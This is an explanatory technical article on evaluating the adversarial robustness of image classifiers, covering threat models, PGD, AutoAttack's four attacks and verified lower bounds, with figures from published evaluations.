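# Evaluating adversarial robustness with AutoAttack and spatial transformation attacks

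## What is robust accuracy, and why can an attack only give an upper bound on it?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual measure of its quality is clean accuracy, the share of unchanged test images that it classifies correctly. A classifier can have almost perfect clean accuracy and still be easy to mislead. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network normally on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 99.2% on the unchanged test images and 6.4% after a simple attack altered their pixels.

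An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Robust accuracy, also called adversarial accuracy, is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after an attack. Most of what follows concerns two kinds of attack. AutoAttack, an ensemble of four searches with fixed settings, looks for small changes to pixel values. Spatial attacks rotate, shift or warp the image.

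*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions three reasons to measure robustness: security against real attackers, the study of worst-case behaviour, and the gap between machine and human vision. Worst-case behaviour matters even when nobody means harm. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it quickly.

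### Scores, loss and the threat model

A classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values, usually scaled between 0 and 1, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The network converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss measures how badly the classifier does on an image, and is usually the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. For example, if three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the first two logits were swapped, the classifier would predict the wrong class and the loss would be 1.41.

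Attackers use the loss because a tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the model's answer the same but changes the loss slightly. Whether the loss rises or falls shows the attacker which way to change the pixel. However, the loss is only a proxy for whether the answer is wrong, and it can rise without the answer changing.

Counting adversarial examples requires a threat model, which specifies which changes to an input are legitimate and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A white-box attack can use the model's parameters and its gradients, the slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel. A black-box attack has only the model's outputs for inputs it submits. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of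 Security* (2018) lists in more detail what a defender might reveal or keep secret: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, any randomness at test time, and access to queries. Its minimum for a convincing threat model is an attacker who knows the architecture and training algorithm and may query the model. A defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

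An attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a limit, epsilon, on the size of the change to the image, measured in an l_p norm. The l_infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. When those values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each one move by up to 8 of the original steps in either direction. A red value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and every other value in the picture can change by up to the same amount independently. Some papers write this limit as "epsilon = 8". On MNIST the usual limit is much larger, 0.3, or about 76 of the 255 steps.

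The l_2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An attacker can therefore change some pixels more by changing others less. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. An l_2 limit of 0.5 would permit a change of about 128 steps to a single value, or about 2.3 steps to every value. An epsilon in one norm is therefore not equivalent to the same number in another.

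All such limits rest on the assumption that a permitted change leaves the image's true class unchanged. This assumption fails when epsilon is too large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at epsilon = 0.7 could not have been right.

### A worst case for each image

Write $S(x)$ for the set of all images that the threat model permits an attacker to make from $x$, including $x$ itself. For test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct classes $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a classifier $f$, the true robust accuracy is

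$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(z) = y_i \text{ for every } z \in S(x_i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An image counts as a failure if the model misclassifies even one point in $S(x_i)$. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) argues that this discards information, because a defence that removes most but not all of the adversarial examples around every image can score 0%, the same as no defence. The objection is fair if the goal is to measure how common adversarial examples are, but it is weaker if the concern is a capable attacker, who needs to find only one.

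Robust accuracy is hard to measure because the classifier must be correct for every permitted image. A few hundred random samples can estimate an average but not a worst case, and with thousands of pixel values there are too many permitted images to check them all. Evaluators therefore search for an adversarial example. If they find one, $r_i = 0$, and anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on the example. If they find none, there may be none to find, or the search may have been too short, started in the wrong place or followed a misleading gradient.

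So the error can only make robust accuracy look too high. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the attack fails on image $i$ and 0 if it succeeds. If the attack succeeds, both $s_i$ and $r_i$ are 0, and if it fails, $s_i$ is 1 and $r_i$ is at most 1. Hence $s_i \geq r_i$ for every image, and the average of the $s_i$, which is the robust accuracy that papers report, is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The upper bound holds only if the attack stays within the threat model, because an example that exceeds the limit does not count. It also applies only to the test images that the evaluator attacked. The true robust accuracy on a new set of images may be higher or lower because of sampling variation.

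### Projected gradient descent

The standard search for small pixel changes is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an l_infinity limit, Mądry and colleagues write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\alpha$ the step size. Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. The attack increases the loss, but its name includes "descent" because this is equivalent to descent on the negative loss.

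The formula uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the l_infinity norm limits the change to each pixel value separately. Over a step small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, the attacker therefore gains most by moving every value the full distance $\alpha$ in its favourable direction, however small its gradient entry. An l_2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and values with larger gradient entries in magnitude change more.

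After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest point of the permitted set. For l_infinity, it clips each value. For example, if a pixel starts at 100, the limit is 8 and the search has reached 107, an upward step of 2 gives 109, which is clipped to 108. Values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a pixel that starts at 3 can go down by only 3. For l_2, the projection shrinks the whole change to length epsilon if it is longer than epsilon.

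The search usually starts at a random point in the permitted set instead of at the original image. The loss has many separate peaks, and a search from one starting point reaches only one of them. A restart runs the search again from another random point, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size epsilon from the original image. FGSM is the attack that reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 6.4%.

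Mądry and colleagues' results for a second MNIST network show how much the effort put into an attack matters. They had made this network more robust through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples that PGD finds during the training itself. They kept the network and the limit of 0.3 the same throughout.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
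| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

A reader who saw only the FGSM row would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least 6.3 points. The last row is not the true robust accuracy either. Mądry and colleagues had some grounds for trusting PGD, because when they ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. A public leaderboard, *mnist challenge*, accepted white-box attacks on one fixed MNIST network until May 2022 and listed the network's accuracy under each. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse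 Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack for an MNIST model from the same work, compared with 89.62% in the original evaluation. That model had a slightly different clean accuracy of 98.53%.

### Two attacks on ten images

Several attacks together can give a tighter upper bound than any one of them alone if the evaluator counts an image as robust only when every attack fails on it. Suppose a classifier gets ten images right and two attacks each fool it on four of them, with two images fooled by both. Each attack alone leaves six images correctly classified, but together they leave four.

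| | Images fooled | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Attack B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Either attack | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

Reporting only the stronger attack's result would give a robust accuracy of 60%. But the two attacks together fool six of the ten images, so the true robust accuracy cannot exceed 40%. The combined figure would be 60% if both attacks fooled the same four images, and 20% if they had none in common. The evaluator has to record the results for each image, because the separate percentages don't show this overlap.

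Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result over all attacks for each image, then averaging over the images. AutoAttack's score is computed this way. The order matters in practice because, as Croce and Hein note, attacks with similar scores often succeed on different images. Adding another attack can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

### Bounds from below

Only a proof can give a lower bound. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, train networks so that such proofs succeed more often. Part of their method is interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the interval that the threat model allows, say from 0.2 to 0.8, and then computes, layer by layer, an interval that is certain to contain each unit's output. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the margin between the correct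 class's logit and each other class's logit. If all these minimums are above zero, no permitted change can alter the answer, and the image counts as verified. If any is below zero, the image may or may not be safe, because the intervals ignore how the units depend on one another and so grow wider than necessary.

Croce and Hein give both an upper and a lower bound for an MNIST model trained by this method, at an l_infinity limit of 0.3. Its clean accuracy is 98.38%. The original evaluation reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, which AutoAttack reduced to 93.96%. The verified lower bound is 93.32%, and no attack under the same threat model can push accuracy below it. The true robust accuracy on this test set therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, a gap of 64 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, and the original figure was at least 2.42 percentage points too high.

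Lower and upper bounds are rarely this close, and a model with a narrow gap can still have low clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the model with Zhang and colleagues' best verified result has a lower bound of 33.06% and 34.58% accuracy under 200-step PGD, but its clean accuracy is only 45.98%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, but no guaranteed lower bound. A weak verification method can also give a lower bound that is too low, just as a weak attack gives an upper bound that is too high. For a small MNIST network trained with interval bounds, Zhang and colleagues obtained verified accuracies of 89.32%, 34.74% and 2.23% from three methods of proof, at the same limit of 0.3. Finding the exact robust accuracy is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for large networks. For most models, the only available bound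 is therefore the upper bound from attacks.

### Changes that a pixel limit leaves out

The l_p norms compare two images position by position. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) observe in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images very close in an l_p norm look alike, but that images can also look alike when they are far apart in the norm, as after a slight rotation or shift. If a picture with a sharp edge between black and white is moved sideways by one pixel, values along the edge jump from 0 to 1. This is the largest l_infinity change possible, about 32 times the 8/255 limit, yet a person would hardly notice it. A search confined to small pixel changes never tries such an image, so its result doesn't show whether the classifier can handle one. Spatial attacks therefore need their own threat model, with limits in degrees of rotation and pixels of displacement. The definition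 of robust accuracy stays the same, with $S(x)$ as the set of permitted rotated and shifted copies, and a search that misses some of those copies again gives only an upper bound.

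## How does AutoAttack search for adversarial examples?

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. The first uses Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to maximise the cross-entropy loss. The second runs APGD again with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, targeting nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and uses no gradients.

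Croce and Hein wanted a test that evaluators don't have to tune, because badly tuned attacks had made many defences look more robust than they were. They traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. APGD removes the fixed step size, and the DLR loss is an alternative to cross-entropy. FAB and Square Attack already existed and work on different principles.

### From one attack to the next

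AutoAttack first classifies the unchanged images and sets aside those that the model gets wrong, since they already count as errors. It attacks the rest using APGD with cross-entropy (APGD-CE). It then classifies the images that the attack returned, drops each test image whose returned version the model gets wrong, and passes the remaining test images to the next attack. The process ends after Square Attack, or earlier if no images remain. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that remain at the end.

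Apart from random variation, this score is the same as if all four attacks ran on every image and the evaluator took the worst result for each. Skipping images on which an earlier attack succeeded saves time, but it makes the drop in accuracy at each stage a poor measure of how strong the later attacks are. In the earlier ten-image example, attack B can succeed on four images, but if it ran after attack A, it would receive only six images and succeed on two. The software has a separate mode that runs each attack on the whole test set, which allows a fair comparison.

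In *Less is More*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) counted forward and backward passes for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an l_infinity limit of 8/255. The last column of the table gives the average number of passes each attack added per image, over 1,000 test images. The third column gives the maximum for one image, calculated from the attack settings at two passes per APGD step, three per FAB step and one per Square Attack step.

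| Attack, in order | Runs per image | Passes if no run succeeds | Mean passes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 | 196 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,800 | 1,244 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 steps | about 2,700 | 1,850 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of up to 5,000 steps | 5,000 | 3,393 |

An image that survives every attack therefore requires about 9,700 passes, slightly more than half of them for Square Attack. About 68% of the images reached the last two attacks, so the means in those rows are about 68% of the maximum. Testing a weak model takes much less computation than testing a robust one, because most of its images drop out at the first stage.

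### How APGD sets its step size

When PGD uses a fixed step size, large steps cover the permitted set quickly but overshoot the peaks of the loss, while small steps climb the nearest peak and may miss a higher one. Croce and Hein found that the loss under a fixed step size levels off after a few iterations. APGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows.

It starts from a random change scaled to the full size of the limit. For an l_infinity limit, one step consists of an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point $v$, followed by a correction for momentum:

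$$v^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^t + \eta^t\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t)\right)\right)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^t + 0.75\,(v^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\right)$$

Here $\eta^t$ is the current step size. Each update adds three quarters of the gradient step and a quarter of the previous move to the current point. For an $l_2$ limit, the attack uses the rescaled gradient instead of its sign, as in ordinary PGD.

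The first step size is $2\epsilon$, the full width of a pixel's allowed range. Suppose the limit is 8 and a pixel value has just moved from its original 100 to 104. If the gradient now points to a lower value, a step of 16 leads to 88, which the projection clips to 92. Ordinary PGD would move to 92. APGD moves to 104 − 9 + 1 = 96, because it takes three quarters of that 12-point drop and its momentum term adds a quarter of the earlier 4-point rise. Croce and Hein included momentum because the early steps are so large that each could otherwise cancel the one before it.

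APGD reconsiders the step size only at certain checkpoints. A fixed rule sets the intervals between them. If $d_j$ is the length of the $j$-th interval, as a fraction of the total number of iterations, then $d_1 = 0.22$ and

$$d_{j+1} = \max(d_j - 0.03,\ 0.06).$$

The first interval is 22% of the iteration budget, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the last, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, so the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

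At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds. One is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss:

$$\sum_{i=w_{j-1}}^{w_j - 1} \mathbf{1}\left[L(x^{i+1}) > L(x^i)\right] < 0.75\,(w_j - w_{j-1}),$$

where $w_j$ is the iteration at the $j$-th checkpoint. At iteration 22, for instance, APGD halves the step size if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. The other condition is that the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found so far has not improved since. This catches searches that go round in circles. A search whose loss rises three times and then falls back on every fourth step meets the 75% requirement indefinitely without getting anywhere.

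Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because a more local search should be around the best candidate. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255. If APGD halves it at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step size is down to 0.125/255 by iteration 93.

The checkpoints are set as fractions of the iteration budget, so a longer run explores for more iterations before it narrows its search. Croce and Hein ran APGD with budgets between 25 and 1,000 iterations on four robust models. With a larger budget, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. The number of iterations is APGD's only free parameter, and AutoAttack fixes it at 100. APGD usually beats PGD with a fixed step size, by a margin that depends on the model and the step size.

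### Why cross-entropy can fail, and the DLR loss

A better step size does not help if the gradient itself is zero. Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x, y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The correct class has weight $p_y - 1$, which is negative, and each other class is weighted by its probability. A step along the gradient therefore lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others, especially those of the most probable classes. When the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, all these weights are close to zero.

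In exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter for an l_infinity attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, where anything below about $10^{-45}$ becomes zero. For example, logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the first belongs to the correct class, give probabilities of 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006 and a usable gradient. Multiplying all the classifier's logits by 100 keeps the order of the classes the same for every image, so the classifier gives the same answers and has the same adversarial examples. But the second class's probability is now $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, which the computer stores as zero. The first probability becomes exactly 1, and every weight becomes zero, as does the gradient. Since the sign of zero is zero, PGD doesn't move.

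The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another. Write $z_{(1)}$ for the highest logit, $z_{(2)}$ for the second highest, and so on. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

In the example it is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is again −0.5. Adding a constant to all the logits also leaves it unchanged, because the constant cancels in each difference.

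| Single precision | Logits × 1 | Logits × 10 | Logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy weight, correct class | −0.138 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy weight, second class | 0.117 | 0.000000002 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The middle column shows that the gradient becomes inaccurate before it vanishes completely. When the logits are ten times their original size, the correct class's probability already rounds to 1, so the gradient loses the part that lowers the correct class's logit and keeps only the part that raises the others.

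DLR is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and positive only when it is wrong. In the example, its gradient has a weight of 0.25 on the second logit and −0.125 on both the first and the third. A step that increases DLR therefore brings the second logit closer to the first and pushes the third down. Croce and Hein chose the denominator for this effect, because it steers the search towards points where the top two logits are nearly equal and the prediction is about to change.

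They tested the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, using 1,000 test images and an l_infinity limit of 0.031. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss after dividing the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits does not change the model's predictions, but it gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. APGD's adaptive step size did not fix the problem with the cross-entropy loss. In their full evaluation of the same model, APGD-CE left 79.67% accuracy, close to the clean accuracy of 81.30%, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss left 41.16%.

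An older alternative is the loss of Carlini and Wagner (CW), $-z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$, which is the numerator of DLR. It too becomes positive when the classifier is wrong, but it grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle still disable it. On 43 models trained for l_infinity robustness, the average accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with DLR. DLR's average gain over CW is small, and a stronger reason to prefer it is that on individual models CW was up to 21% worse and never more than 5% better. For models trained for l_2 robustness, the three losses differed only marginally.

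Croce and Hein nevertheless kept the cross-entropy loss for the first attack because it is widely used and gave the best results against randomised defences, whose output varies from one run to the next. Maximising this loss lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class as far as possible, which makes the image more likely to stay misclassified when the output varies.

### Nine target classes

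The second attack replaces the best wrong class in the numerator of DLR with one chosen class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}.$$

The denominator also had to change. If $t$ were the third-ranked class and the classifier were right, the old denominator would equal the numerator with its sign reversed, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero. The new denominator uses the average of the third and fourth logits, so the formula needs at least four classes. In the example, the loss is now −4/4.5, or about −0.89, when the third class is the target.

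AutoAttack picks the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unchanged image and runs 100 steps of APGD towards each. Any wrong answer counts as a success, whether or not it is the target. Using different targets sends the search in nine different directions. With the untargeted loss, several runs may move towards the same class, because that loss always favours the wrong class that currently has the highest logit.

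MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes, so nine targets cover every possible mistake. They cover only 9 of the 99 wrong classes on CIFAR-100, and 9 of 999 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. Using a fixed number of targets keeps the amount of computation the same however many classes there are. This choice rests on the assumption that the wrong classes the model scores highest are the easiest to reach.

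Croce and Hein compared the targeted attacks with their untargeted versions, which they ran with five random restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases for APGD-DLR and in 29 of 32 for FAB. The largest gap for APGD-DLR was on a CIFAR-10 model by Kim and Wang, where the untargeted version left 48.41% accuracy and the targeted version left 35.93%. Part of the advantage may come from extra computation, because the targeted attacks used nine runs of 100 steps instead of five. On MNIST the untargeted attacks were usually stronger, which Croce and Hein accepted because Square Attack beat both on that dataset.

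### FAB: finding the nearest mistake

PGD and APGD try to raise the loss within the permitted set. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an attack that instead looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, even if that change is larger than epsilon. AutoAttack then counts the result as a success only if the change is within epsilon.

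Let $g(x) = z_t(x) - z_y(x)$ be the lead of the target class over the correct class. It is negative while the correct class is ahead, and the decision boundary between the two classes is the set of images where $g = 0$. This boundary is curved, but close to the current image $x^i$ a flat one approximates it:

$$g(x^i) + \nabla g(x^i) \cdot (v - x^i) = 0.$$

The images $v$ that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in a space with thousands of dimensions. Its l_infinity distance from $x^i$ is $|g(x^i)|$ divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the l_2 distance, the divisor is the gradient's Euclidean length.

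For example, if the correct class leads by 2 and the absolute gradient entries add up to 50, the estimated distance is 0.04, or about 10 of the 255 steps. If the logits were 100 times as large, the lead would be 200 and the sum 5,000, so the distance would still be 0.04. FAB, like DLR, is therefore unaffected by the scale of the logits.

Each iteration then goes through the following steps.

1. FAB projects the current image onto the hyperplane, which means that it finds the nearest point on it whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1. This takes about as long as sorting the pixel values. If no such point exists, FAB moves to the corner of the valid range closest to the hyperplane.
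2. It projects the original image onto the same hyperplane and mixes the two results. The original image's share is at most 10% in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, and smaller when the current image is already near the boundary, where the flat approximation is most accurate. The mixing keeps the search from drifting away from the original.
3. It goes slightly past the hyperplane, by 5% of the distance in the same experiments, because this helps to cross the real, curved boundary.
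4. If the classifier now gives a wrong answer, FAB records the image if it is the closest mistake so far. It then shrinks the whole change to 90% of its size and continues from there.

Suppose the first misclassified image that FAB finds has a largest pixel change of 0.040, which is over a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). The shrinking step reduces the change to 0.036, and the next iteration looks for the boundary again from this point, which is closer to the original image. FAB can follow the boundary inwards in this way until the change is within the limit. After the last iteration, a short search along the line between the best misclassified image and the original usually reduces the change further.

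The basic idea comes from DeepFool, an earlier attack that also projects onto flat approximations of the boundary. DeepFool ignores the valid pixel range until after the projection and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input, so its changes tend to be larger than necessary. On an MNIST model, Croce and Hein added the new elements one at a time and found that each made the attack stronger.

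At every iteration, the untargeted form of FAB compares the boundaries to all the wrong classes and chooses the nearest, which requires the gradient of every logit. On CIFAR-100 that is 100 gradients with 3,072 entries each, or 307,200 numbers per image. The targeted form requires only the gradient of $g$, which has 3,072 entries regardless of the number of classes. AutoAttack uses the targeted form with nine target classes.

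A second rescaling test shows how much scale invariance helps. It uses a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues trained with a special loss but without adversarial training. The original evaluation reported 31.4% robust accuracy.

| Attack | Step size | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | epsilon/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | epsilon/2 | 90.2% |
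| PGD on cross-entropy, logits divided by a million | epsilon/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, logits divided by a million | epsilon/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB | none | 0.3% |

The network had almost no robustness. An evaluator who knew to divide the logits could have exposed most of this weakness with PGD, but FAB exposed it without any adjustment.

A single run of FAB on its own can also give the robust accuracy for every epsilon, since it records the size of the smallest perturbation it finds that makes the classifier mislabel each image. AutoAttack loses this benefit because it runs FAB only on images for which APGD found no adversarial example. FAB still relies on the gradients of the logits, and it can fail where the classifier's output jumps instead of changing smoothly.

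### Square Attack: random patches

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's scores. The attack uses random search, making a random change to the current image and keeping the change only if the result is better. Each new attempt therefore builds on the changes already kept, rather than starting from an independent random image.

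"Better" here means a smaller margin, $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$. The attack succeeds and stops once the margin is negative. The search only compares margins, so multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't affect it, and neither does a vanishing or misleading gradient.

For an l_infinity limit, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly raises or lowers each colour channel by the full epsilon. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which process an image through small filters that slide across it, are particularly sensitive to such stripes. Each later proposal changes a square in a random position. Within the square, the attack moves all the red values to either the upper or the lower limit, chosen at random, and does the same independently for green and blue. If a red value was originally 100 and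 the limit is 8, it is always either 92 or 108 during the search. Successful l_infinity changes usually move values to these limits, and trying only those values leaves far fewer possibilities.

The squares shrink as the search goes on, much as APGD's steps do. AutoAttack starts with squares that cover 80% of the image and halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, each of which is a forward pass. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the sides of the squares shrink from 29 pixels to 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and then 4. The schedule was designed for 10,000 queries and has two further halvings, at 6,000 and 8,000. AutoAttack stops at 5,000 queries without compressing the schedule, so it never reaches the smallest squares.

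The l_2 version has to work differently because an l_2 limit applies to the combined size of all the changes. It picks two square windows and removes the existing change from one so that it can make a stronger change in the other. The new pattern has two centres of opposite sign and fades with distance from them, which imitates the concentrated changes that l_2 attacks typically find. The total change always has an l_2 length of exactly epsilon before the pixel values are clipped to the valid range.

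Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a random search of this general kind approaches a point where the gradient is zero if the function is smooth and the proposals meet certain conditions. One condition does not directly hold for the l_infinity squares. Even where the proof applies, such a point need not be an adversarial example, so a failed run of Square Attack does not prove that the image has no adversarial examples.

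### Fixed settings and versions

An evaluator using the standard version supplies the model, the images with their correct classes, the norm and epsilon. All other settings are the same for every dataset and model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites these fixed settings and the variety of attacks as reasons for AutoAttack's popularity.

 The paper (2026) applies the same four attacks to 1,024 validation images for each of its models, at several l_infinity limits.

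The name AutoAttack refers to several different sets of attacks. According to the official documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack*, it switched to targeted APGD-DLR and targeted FAB in August 2020. The introduction to Croce and Hein's paper still mentions five restarts for each white-box attack, apparently left over from the earlier design, but the body of the paper describes the same set of attacks as the current standard version.

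| Version | Attacks, in order |
|---|---|
| standard, l_infinity and l_2 | APGD-CE (1 run), targeted APGD-DLR (9 classes), targeted FAB (9 classes), Square Attack (5,000 queries) |
| plus | APGD-CE, untargeted APGD-DLR and untargeted FAB (5 runs each), Square Attack (5,000 queries), targeted APGD-DLR and targeted FAB (9 classes each) |
| rand | APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR (1 run each), with 20 gradients averaged at every step |
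| standard, l_1 | APGD-CE (5 runs), targeted APGD-DLR (5 classes), targeted FAB (9 classes), Square Attack (5,000 queries) |

The plus version adds restarts and untargeted attacks to the standard version, so it takes more compute and should give an equal or slightly lower score. The rand version is for classifiers with a random component. It leaves out FAB, whose results lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation in the classifier can undo them. A custom option lets the evaluator choose any subset of the attacks and change their settings.

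The l_1 version, added in March 2021, required a new form of APGD. The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is 12, which would allow 12 values to go from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 values to move by about one of the 255 steps. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that earlier l_1 versions of PGD used only part of the allowed change, because they projected the change onto the l_1 limit before clipping the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

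Projecting onto the l_1 limit and then clipping to the valid pixel range can leave part of the allowed change unused. Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.2, the limit is 0.5, and a step proposes to raise both by 0.6. Projection onto the l_1 limit reduces each increase to 0.25. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum value of 1, so clipping leaves increases of 0.1 and 0.25, a total of 0.35. The exact projection applies both constraints together and gives increases of 0.1 and 0.4, which total 0.5. It takes no longer to compute, up to a constant factor, and it lets the attack reach images that the older method could not.

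The l_1 form of APGD also adjusts how many pixel values it changes in each step. It starts with a fifth of them, about 614 on CIFAR-10. At regular intervals, it counts how many values in the best image so far differ from the original, and resets the number to change per step to two thirds of that count. If the number to change per step has stopped falling, the step size shrinks. Otherwise, the step size returns to its initial value of epsilon.

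Finally, the attack starts by searching a larger set than the permitted one. It spends the first 30% of its iterations within a limit of three times epsilon, the next 30% within twice epsilon, and the last 40% within epsilon. Each time the limit shrinks, the attack projects its current result onto the smaller set and continues. This helps because the images with the highest loss tend to lie on the edges of the l_1 set, and a search confined to that set takes many iterations to find them. In a larger set, these images lie in the interior, so the search can approach them from any side.

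## What does the ensemble find that a single attack misses?

In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on defences from recent conference papers, most of which had originally been tested with PGD or weaker attacks such as FGSM. The main comparison covered 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same image. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, whose reported accuracy was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's result. That figure came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts and 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

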